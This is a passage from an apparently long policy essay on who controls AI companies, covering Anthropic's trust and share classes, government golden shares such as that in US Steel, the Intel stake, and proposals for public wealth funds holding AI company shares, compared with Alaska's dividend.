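The listing changed who could abolish the Trust. In June 2026, before Anthropic had disclosed the new share structure, Fortune (2026) described the supermajority as a "kill switch" in the hands of investors. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because of this supermajority power.

Outside investors can no longer assemble a supermajority of the general vote without the founders, because together they hold only 49.9 percent. Mowshowitz, who read the *Form S-1* closely, interprets it as giving the power to the founders and employees, who can overrule the Trust if they act together.

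The filing's description of the stock fits that reading. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the founders, and these shares give them no financial stake and a vote only on certain matters. A company has little reason to create such a class unless it wants employees' consent to particular decisions, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The trustees' protection depends on what percentage of employees must agree. In a crisis, a popular chief executive could probably win a vote that needed a bare majority, but a few hundred worried researchers might be able to block one that needed nine-tenths.

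The change has advantages for safety. A hedge fund can't buy enough stock to abolish the Trust, and Amazon and Google can't abolish it by threatening to vote their shares. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they cared about the risks of AI, and they would know more about a dangerous model than investors.

Employees have their own financial interests, though. Class E stock pays nothing, but many of its holders also own ordinary shares, whose value would fall if directors chosen by the trustees stopped a major product. Anthropic's structure would let its staff exert, through a lawful vote, the kind of pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. The founders and employees whom the Trust is supposed to restrain could then end that restraint.

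The trustees should gain influence as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* presents the structure as a plan for long after the company's leaders depart. Popular AI notes that a majority of the remaining founders votes the founders' share, which keeps its 50.1 percent only while it is in force. Once the share lapsed, scattered public investors would decide the general vote, and the trustees would be the only organized group left with the power to elect directors.

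Until then, departures could concentrate power among the remaining founders. Four of the seven founders are needed to direct the share, but if two left and the share remained in force, three would be enough. The Trust would also be strongest after the founders leave, which may be many years from now. Anthropic's business plan assumes that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI, so the most dangerous decisions may come while the founders are still there.

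### Power shared with whom?

The trustees and the founders' company together elect every director. Four founders can direct the Class F share's vote. If the trustees choose directors by majority, as they choose new trustees, three of them can direct the Class T share's vote. Seven people could therefore choose the whole board of a company worth $1.5 trillion, subject to whatever approval the fourth Trust seat requires.

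This arrangement still divides power. In the 100-share company, one founder with 60 votes could pick every director, and nobody else could stop it. Anthropic's founders can normally choose only three of seven directors. The trustees who choose the other four have no money in the company, have a legal duty to consider the people it affects, and did not build the models whose safety they have to consider. Because the two small groups have different motives, they are harder to corrupt or mislead than a single group would be.

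It is harder to see how the Trust shares power with the public. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen all the others. The final prospectus requires them to notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making new appointments, but the public has no right to nominate, object to or remove a trustee. If the trustees ignored the Trust's purpose, the company and some large stockholders could sue, but the people Anthropic says it created the Trust to benefit could not. OpenAI's Foundation also chooses its own directors, but two elected attorneys general can at least take it to court.

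Morley and colleagues' comparison with hospitals is helpful. Few people think a nonprofit hospital is illegitimate just because its patients don't elect its board. But a hospital usually works under licenses, medical law and the supervision of an attorney general, and a patient who distrusts it can often go to another one. Anthropic set up the Trust because comparable laws for AI did not yet exist, and someone worried about what its models might do to the world can't avoid the risk by choosing another company.

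The Trust gets a mixed result on Beetham's three tests of legitimate power. The trustees gained their power according to established rules, though for three years outsiders could read only some of those rules. Many people would accept the principle behind the Trust, that those who judge whether a product is safe should not profit from selling it. But the Trust fails the test of consent. Investors accepted the arrangement when they bought the stock, and employees did when they took their jobs, but the rest of the public has had no comparable chance to agree or refuse.

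The trustees could change part of this without amending anything, because they can already appoint whomever they choose after giving the required notice. They could publish the reasons for their appointments, invite nominations from outside the company, or ask a public body to propose a candidate for the empty fifth seat. Anthropic's stockholders would have no vote on that choice, but the founders and employees might still be able to overrule it if they disliked the result.

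## Golden shares and passive state holdings

Anthropic's trustees have votes but no financial stake. Similarly, a golden share gives a government vetoes but no money. With a passive holding, the government gains when the company does well but has no say in what it does. The United States acquired one of each in the summer of 2025. Its golden share in US Steel has no market value, but officials kept a steel mill running by threatening to use it. Its one-tenth stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth about $52 billion by June 2026, but the government has promised to vote those shares as Intel's board recommends.

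### From British privatization to the European Court

In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government sold many of Britain's state-owned companies to private investors. Ministers worried about who might end up owning them, so they often kept a single "golden share" with special powers. Its holder could typically block a takeover, appoint directors or stop a change in the company's structure, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). Other European governments copied the idea. Britain still has golden shares in the defense manufacturers Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, and it obtained one in Royal Mail when a Czech group bought the company in 2025 (Hult, 2025, *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*).

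A golden share can cost other shareholders money even if it pays nothing. In the British water and electricity industries, golden shares capped any one shareholder's votes at 15 percent, which discouraged takeovers and left managers with little reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. After the caps expired, buyers acquired 11 of the 12 regional electricity companies within two years and paid shareholders large premiums.

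European Union law protects the free movement of capital between member countries, and the European Court of Justice treated golden shares as an obstacle to it. Between 2000 and 2013 the court issued 18 rulings on them and upheld only two arrangements. In a 2007 case about Volkswagen, it held that special rights restrict investment even if the government never uses them. A government could justify such rights by an overriding public interest, but only if the rights did not discriminate and went no further than that interest required. In 2003 the court ruled against Britain's golden share in its airports authority.

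The European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in the energy sector. As Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025) explains, the Belgian government could oppose only specific decisions, had to justify its objections and was subject to judicial review. The Court was protecting investors, but the same conditions would also show citizens how and why their government used a veto.

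Governments that lost golden shares in court did not always lose influence. ECGI cites research by the political scientist Benjamin Werner, who found that countries gave up golden shares more willingly when they had other ways to protect the same interests. France could do without its share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany had no such alternative at Volkswagen and fought for years to keep a blocking minority for the state of Lower Saxony. A golden share therefore looks most attractive where there is no regulator, and the United States has no agency that licenses AI models.

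### The US Steel share

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, offered to buy US Steel in late 2023. President Joe Biden blocked the sale shortly before leaving office, and Donald Trump at first promised to do the same. Trump approved it in June 2025, after Nippon had promised more investment and agreed to give the government a golden share. Nippon's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, said the share was his company's own idea and would leave Nippon enough management freedom.

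Without the consent of whoever controls the share, US Steel cannot take a range of steps that Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) and Newsio (2025) list. They include:

- reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment
- closing or idling plants, with some exceptions
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
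- cutting employees' base salaries through 2030
- buying an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the investment commitment at $14 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The government and the two companies did not publish the full national security agreement behind the share, so outsiders had to reconstruct its terms from company filings and officials' statements.

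The holder also appoints one director. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global understood that the share would carry no equity and would serve as "the hook to get the director."

US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the consent power. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the charter's wording does not support this. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* concludes that Trump received a personal veto. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump wrote that he held the share, delegated its vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer,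 as the government's director.

The change may matter little in practice, because the next president will still choose the people who run the Treasury and Commerce departments. But it could matter in court, because the main American statute for challenging federal agencies' decisions does not cover the president. US Steel might therefore find a veto by Trump harder to contest than one by the Treasury. The European Court would probably have rejected a veto on those terms.

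### The Granite City mill

In September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November but keep paying them. Lutnick called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), which cites a Wall Street Journal story.

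Trump apparently never had to refuse consent formally, because the threat was enough. The case also shows that a veto can work as an order, although the golden share in the 100-share company did not let the government make the company do anything. If a company needs permission to close a mill, an official who withholds it is in effect ordering the company to keep the mill open.

The steelworkers' union opposed both the takeover of US Steel and the golden share, and its president at the time, David McCall, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation." The share, which the union does not control, still gave it some job protections that it would normally have had to win by bargaining, and these were already in place when it negotiated a new contract in 2026. But the share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States,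 one of the union's main fears. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), called the share "a wild card" under a president who is not defined by support for unions. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, a lawyer who represents employers worried that managers might agree to terms that the government could then veto.

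### China's special management shares

The Chinese government began using a similar tool on internet companies in the 2010s. A state-backed investor buys a very small stake, called a special management share, and gets a say in important decisions. Hult lists stakes in the social network Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou, and reported stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's creator, ByteDance.

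A typical stake is about 1 percent, often in the subsidiary that holds a platform's Chinese licenses. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to fill one of its three board seats. At Weibo, the state's investor also chose one of a subsidiary's three directors and could veto certain decisions about content.

The Chinese state gains little from one percent of a subsidiary's profits. Its one director out of three cannot win a vote alone, but sees the board's papers and hears about plans before the public does. The government could already censor platforms and revoke their licenses. The board seat also lets it shape decisions earlier and more quietly. ECGI suggests that the known stakes may be only part of a wider network of state influence.

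### The Intel holding

In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake that made it the company's largest shareholder. It funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. *Wind of change*, an online essay, put Intel's share price at around $120 in 2026. At that price, the government had gained about $43 billion.

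The U.S. government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel carries votes but no board seat, although *Wind of change* describes it as having neither. The government agreed to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions, which strengthens whoever already runs the company. If every stockholder voted on a proposal that the board opposed, the government's shares would count against it, and supporters would need more than 55 percent of all other votes to win.

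For $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim the money or share in profits. LPE Project, a left-leaning publication about law and political economy, calls the result corporate capture and argues that it erodes the state's ability to direct economic development. The deal looks excellent as an investment so far, but the criticism about control is stronger because the government gave up conditions it could have enforced and took on a duty to support the board.

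The deal sends none of the gain to households. The government can sell the shares and spend the proceeds like other federal money, and a sale would end the arrangement.

A promise to be a passive shareholder does not stop an official from pressing a company by other means. Trump did not need a government stake in Intel to publicly demand, two weeks before the deal, that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign.

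The US government has repeated this approach widely and held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen (2026). In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen argues that these stakes are bids for control with no plan for giving it up. American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, notes that officials acquired them through defense production powers and converted loans, as well as CHIPS Act grants.

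### A veto over an AI company

Few people have proposed a pure veto share for an AI developer. Senator Sanders's bill calls for both money and votes, and most others who want a public stake have asked only for money. The economist Samuel Hammond, for instance, sees a plausible case for "nationalizing part of the upside" but does not endorse votes or board seats for the government, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. However, *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned online essay, lists golden shares among the tools for steering laboratories.

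The closest proposal from a well-known scholar concerns banks. In 2023 Saule Omarova, a law professor Biden had nominated to a senior Treasury post, suggested a golden share in banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. She wanted to give the public "a seat at the table" where banks decide how to manage risks that the public may have to bear. Her argument applies easily to companies that decide when a dangerous AI model is safe to sell.

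The golden share in the 100-share company covered the release of a model that had failed a safety test. If an AI company's testers wanted three more months to study such a model, an official could withhold consent until they had finished. Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors to get the same result. But if the company ran the test and decided whether the model had failed, it would control when the government's veto applied.

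Vetoes over a sale or a move abroad would be easier to write. The government can already block foreign takeovers on security grounds, as Biden did with US Steel. A golden share could also let it block sales to American buyers and stop a company from moving its headquarters or model files overseas. A Verfassungsblog post argues that investment screening is better than golden shares because it can single out risky buyers, whereas a golden share also discourages harmless ones.

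Military use would be the most contentious item on the list. Anthropic has refused to let customers use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* presents this as a dispute over who sets the limits on a strategically important technology. A golden share could settle the dispute either way, depending on which decisions required government consent. Requiring consent for each new military contract would give the government little new power, since the military is already the customer. But if the company needed consent to restrict any lawful government use, officials could block such limits, much as they kept the Granite City mill open, and the company could keep its promises about surveillance only as long as the government agreed with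 them.

The US government already has something like a veto over AI releases without owning shares in the companies. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide for most of that month because of the first American export controls on an AI model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports both events.

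A golden share could make this power more predictable if it replaced telephone calls with a published list of decisions and a fixed procedure. It could also simply add to the government's powers. US Steel's golden share had a public list, but the decision about Granite City still came by telephone.

### Stagnation

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces stagnation and cronyism. It gives three examples. Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it, and the company protected its old copper network while the country fell behind on broadband. At Airbus, the A380 airliner ran more than two years late, and French and German leaders then bargained over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion on Renault shares to defeat a proposal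 that would have kept one vote per share and reduced the state's influence over the carmaker.

R Street calls any partial government stake a golden share, but all three of its examples involve large holdings that carry both a financial interest and votes. They are better evidence about Sanders's plan than about a veto share or the Intel stake. The broadband example is weaker than it looks, because R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where the Swedish and Norwegian governments also held large stakes in their former telephone monopolies, Telia and Telenor. R Street concedes that the Airbus record is mixed, since the company became a serious rival to Boeing. The British electricity companies are better evidence against golden shares, because the special rights shielded their managers from takeover.

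US Steel does not look stagnant so far. At its oldest mill, outside Pittsburgh, Nippon's engineers are upgrading equipment and clearing land for a new rolling mill the length of five football fields, as Davis (2026) reports in *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon*. The golden share protects this kind of investment, though Nippon also had its own reasons to modernize what it had bought. Keeping an unprofitable mill open also has a cost, which will show up slowly. A similar rule at an AI company might oblige it to keep offering an outdated or unsafe model because an official did not want it withdrawn.

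### Favoritism

Critics across the political spectrum worry that a government will favor the companies it partly owns. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, feared getting "stuck with one company or two companies" and then finding that a competitor had a better product, according to *Debatable*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also disliked government equity in AI companies but acknowledged that the idea appeals even to conservatives (Ma, 2026).

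Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake of the kind OpenAI has offered the government would create a conflict of interest even if it carried no votes, because officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a safety order that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost the holder of a 5 percent stake about $426 million. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* cites Norway as a precedent, since its public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The stakes do not seem to have made those companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The post recommends taxing AI companies to share their wealth and governing them by other means.

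A golden share avoids this conflict because it pays nothing. Its holder can still favor one company by approving its release and delaying a rival's, or trade consent for something unrelated. A Verfassungsblog article predicts that leaders will use such powers to please unions or voters. The Granite City decision fits that prediction, though the workers who kept their jobs had good reason to welcome it. R Street raises another concern, which applies to AI but not to steel. People form beliefs from what AI systems tell them, so a government with influence over a developer might distort its models' answers. China's vetoes over Weibo's content show that a state can use a tiny stake to influence what people read.

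Defenders of public ownership answer that better institutions could limit the abuse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) wants a dedicated fund to replace deal-by-deal management of the government's holdings. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. A professional fund could reduce favoritism in buying and selling shares, but it would not settle who should use a veto. The Belgian conditions are more useful for that. A law could give the government the same short list of vetoes at every leading AI company, require it to publish its reasons for each veto, and allow appeals to a court.

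### Who holds the veto

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that once the government owns part of a company, the remaining fight is over who exercises the power and for what ends. The president alone controls the US Steel share, one official acts for him, and neither Congress nor the steelworkers have a vote. American voters can replace the president every four years, but hardly anyone will choose a candidate because of US Steel. Chinese users of Weibo cannot replace the officials who oversee its content, and people outside the United States would have no vote on an American veto over an AI model they use or fear.

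A government could give a golden share to an independent body instead of holding it directly, but independence is hard to establish. In 2019 Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, gave a golden share to a "Public Interest Foundation" that can temporarily replace the company's managers. Outside observers regard the foundation as a proxy for the Russian state.

The holder of a veto can also choose not to use it. US Steel's restrictions protect workers only while the holder refuses consent, and the holder can consent for any reason, including a favor from the company. If a future administration lets the company close a mill, the workers will have no veto of their own. Likewise, if a government with a golden share in an AI company approved the release of a dangerous model, the people exposed to it could not use that share to block the release.

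## A public wealth fund seeded with donated shares

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public fund that would own AI stock and pay the returns to citizens, with no mention of a say in what the companies do. This is close to the opposite of a golden share. The best-tested model for such a fund is Alaska's, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from investments that began with oil money.

### OpenAI's proposal

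OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a list of policy ideas released on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It could hold "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and the many other firms using AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels welcomes the plan as bolder than anything American politicians have offered and notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equities.

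OpenAI gave no size for the fund and left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to seed it. It also left open who would run the fund, whether the fund's shares would carry votes, and whether a later government could spend the returns on something else. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and by June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the document marketing presented as policy, because some of its suggestions amount to pitches for AI products. That criticism applies less to the wealth fund, which would not sell anything for OpenAI, but the proposal is too vague to commit OpenAI to giving anything.

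Altman had made a much more precise proposal, the American Equity Fund, in a 2021 essay. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies it as the precursor of the new plan. Companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 5 percent of each company after two years and about 22 percent after ten. The tax would be mandatory, whereas the fund that OpenAI discussed with officials in 2026 would depend on gifts.

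### Anthropic's suggestions

Anthropic had raised a similar idea six months earlier in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists nine kinds of policy that might deserve study. It places national sovereign wealth funds with AI stakes among the responses to a fast-moving scenario with dramatic job losses. Anthropic stressed that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. It suggested that government investment could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth, which implies some influence over companies, but it didn't explain how that influence would work. It also mentioned a British variant, the AI Bond, which would invest across the AI industry and share the returns around the country.

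By June 2026 Anthropic preferred to start with individual accounts. The federal government had begun opening investment accounts, known as Trump accounts, for newborn children. Anthropic (2026) proposed extending them in stages to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and employees in the jobs most exposed to AI. Under the proposal, holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to let them hold stock in AI companies too.

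Anthropic would start the accounts while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because savings take years to grow, but it concedes that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It mentions sovereign wealth models, alongside basic income, only for a future of unprecedented unemployment, where it says it is less certain of the right answers.

### The talks with Washington

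Altman first put the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, and occasionally discussed it with senior officials afterward. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a US sovereign wealth fund, though the order was not specific to AI. When NOTUS reported on the talks in June 2026, they centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily. The returns could pay for public purposes, such as a dividend to every American household.

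Officials considered putting the stock into Trump accounts or a sovereign wealth fund, according to a Semafor story summarized in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump argued publicly that month that a stake would make Americans rich and that they would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

It is unclear how many companies were involved. According to the American Action Forum, Trump said he had discussed partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and CNBC reported the same.

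On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Reuters relayed the story to other newspapers, including The Jakarta Post (*OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent. The company would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. OpenAI wanted its rivals to do the same, and Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* lists Anthropic, Google and Meta as the companies it meant. None of them is known to have agreed. Someone familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary.

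The law is another obstacle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the government bought its Intel stake with leftover grant money and needed no new appropriation from Congress. It has no similar grants to AI laboratories that it could convert into shares, and the American Action Forum thinks Congress would at least have to set up a fund to receive the donated shares.

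The White House had released no details of the talks as of July, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A Congressional Research Service report covered the talks in late August, but no agreement appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest at the $1.4 trillion minimum it had sought in September. Until the listing, the government would find it hard to sell or value OpenAI shares.

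### What 5 percent would pay

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The fund could pay that out only once. If it paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, a rate a well-run fund can hope to sustain, each person would get about $6, or ten minutes' pay at the average American wage.

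| Companies giving 5 percent | Value of the stake | Per American, once | Per American, each year at a 5 percent payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation ($852 billion) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| OpenAI at its December 2026 target ($1.25 trillion) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| OpenAI at its target and Anthropic at its listing price ($2.75 trillion together) | $137.5 billion | $404 | $20 |

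To pay every American $1,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $6.8 trillion. If it owned 5 percent of each company, the companies would have to be worth a combined $136 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The fund would need a much larger stake, or the companies would have to grow beyond anything in today's stock market.

The fund could pay even the $6 only if it could raise cash. OpenAI pays no dividends, so at first the fund would have to sell shares. Its stake in the company would then shrink, and the fund would keep its value only if the share price rose fast enough to make up for the sales.

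Stock has one advantage over a tax on profits or a windfall clause, which a company can avoid by reinvesting everything. The owner of the shares benefits when the company grows, whatever profit it reports.

Futurism objects that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. The fall in OpenAI's target valuation between September and December would have cut the value of a 5 percent stake by $7.5 billion. OpenAI's outline calls for diversified assets, which would partly address this problem. If the fund sold its donated shares and bought a broad mix of assets, a crash in AI stocks would do less damage. But the fund would also gain less if AI companies came to dominate the economy, the outcome that most worries its supporters.

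### How Alaska sets its dividend

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals goes into the fund, which invests in stocks, bonds, property and other assets around the world. Universal Asset Owners put its value at more than $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026. That is about $123,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, about a thousand times what 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth per American.

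Alaska's constitution allows the state to invest the fund's principal but not to spend it. The earnings are not protected, and a 1982 law sets a formula for sharing them. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and sets aside half of the result for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, 21 percent of that would be $4.2 billion, and $2.1 billion would go to dividends. An equal share for each of 600,000 eligible residents would be $3,500. Children qualify as well as adults, and recipients generally must have lived in the state for a full calendar year.

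The state followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices collapsed, and Alaska, which has neither an income tax nor a statewide sales tax, faced a deficit of several billion dollars. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature had approved for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the 1982 law moved the money to residents automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The state constitution generally prevents legislators from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment had not exempted dividends from this rule, so the legislature has to approve them in each year's budget and the governor may reduce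 them.

The formula is still law, but it no longer determines the dividend. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year to pay for dividends and public services, and legislators bargain over how to divide the money. In 2022, when oil prices were high and an election was approaching, each resident received $3,284, including a one-time payment of $662 for energy costs. In 2025 the payment was $1,000, although the fund was larger than it had been in 2022.

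The dividend is very popular but was cut anyway. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full formula amount and make up for the earlier cuts, but the legislature would not approve the money. Although Alaskans had a formula in law, an enormous fund and a sympathetic governor, the legislators who wrote the budget decided the size of the dividend.

There is a case for that, since legislators who spend the earnings on schools answer to the same voters who would have received larger checks, and a state with a deficit has to find money somewhere. But a household relying on a dividend to replace lost wages could see it fall by two-thirds in three years for reasons unrelated to the fund's performance. An American fund would be at least as exposed to such cuts, because the US Constitution lets Congress decide how to spend federal money, and no Congress can bind the next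 one. The people NOTUS spoke to had settled only on "public purposes," not on a dividend.

Individual accounts would reduce this risk. Congress could stop adding to them, but taking away shares that people already own would be far harder, legally and politically, than cutting a dividend. But the government could not move money between accounts if one group of workers turned out to need it much more than the rest.

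### Does a dividend stop people working?

The main study of the Alaskan dividend's effect on work is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, by economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022). To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, they combined data from other states, weighted so that the mixture matched Alaska's record before 1982, and then compared Alaska with that mixture after that.

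Jones and Marinescu found no effect on the share of people who had jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, an increase of about 17 percent. They think some people chose to work less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. This fits with their finding that employment held up better in industries that sell to local customers than in those that sell to the outside world.

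The result is good evidence about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year in a state with a small and unusual economy. It can't show what would happen if a dividend replaced most of a person's wages, or if local shops met the extra demand with AI instead of hiring. A fund of the size that OpenAI has discussed would hardly affect work, because a $6 payment is too small to make people quit their jobs.

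### Oil and AI

Defenders of AI wealth funds often cite Alaska and Norway as proof that the idea works. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are too different from the industries behind those funds for the comparison to hold.

One difference is who owned the resource at the start. Alaska owns much of the land that its oil comes from, so it can set a royalty and refuse to let anyone drill without paying. No government owns the writing and computer code on which companies trained their models, though NOTUS reports the argument that a technology built on collective human knowledge should not benefit only a few owners. A government that relies on donated shares therefore has to accept what the donor offers or require the contribution by law, which would make it a tax.

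Alaska's arrangement is also safer because the state's fund invested its royalties in a broad portfolio instead of relying on shares of the companies that drill there. A rule that slows drilling on the North Slope therefore barely affects this year's dividend. A fund that kept its donated OpenAI stock would be directly exposed to rules that hurt OpenAI's business.

### A regulator that owns stock

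Even a non-voting stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in its own safety decisions about the company. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the public should not want a government that hesitates to impose or enforce safety rules because they "could reduce the value of its own investment." NOTUS also notes that a stake might make a federal bailout more likely. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects this is part of the appeal for the companies, which may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

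The conflict is less new than it sounds, however, because the federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. If OpenAI made $100 billion in taxable profit, the Treasury would collect $21 billion, and a 5 percent stake would entitle the government to less than $4 billion of the remainder. If the prospect of that $4 billion would make the government more lenient toward OpenAI, the prospect of the $21 billion should already have done so.

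But a stake in one company distorts decisions in a way that a general tax does not. Suppose regulators delay an OpenAI model by three months and its customers switch to Anthropic. The Treasury still collects tax on the profits, now from Anthropic, but the government's OpenAI shares lose value. Officials would therefore have a reason to favor OpenAI. The loss would also be more visible, because investors adjust a share price within minutes of a safety order, whereas a drop in tax revenue shows up years later and nobody can trace it to a particular decision.

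If every leading laboratory gave the same 5 percent, as OpenAI wants, officials would have little to gain from favoring one of them. But they would still have a stake in the industry as a whole, which would give them a reason to resist rules that slow everyone down. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and that the incentive to help such companies grow fits the administration's preference for light regulation.

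Separating the fund from the donor companies and the regulator would help more than equality. Congress could require the fund to sell donated stock on a fixed schedule and buy a broad portfolio, as OpenAI's April outline more or less implies. It could also keep the regulator separate from the fund's manager. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* describes one reported proposal for an independent self-regulatory body for AI that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though such bodies risk being too close to the industry. Neither selling the stock nor separating the regulator from the fund would stop a president from pressuring the regulator directly.

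Axios quotes a blunter answer from Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance: "JUST. TAX. THEM." *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that a tax on the AI sector could pay for the staff who oversee it. Regulators would still have a conflict of interest, because their budget would grow with the industry, but the money would not depend on any one company's share price.

### Does a stake align the public with the companies?

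Supporters see the same incentive as a benefit. If the public owns part of AI, it gains when AI succeeds, and people who feel they are gaining are less likely to fight it. The companies have reason to want less resistance. Quinnipiac polling found that 55 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and local opposition has delayed data center construction.

The argument is weak at the proposed size because a dividend of $6, or even $20, would not change how people feel about losing a job or living beside a data center. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was an attempt to win favor with the administration.

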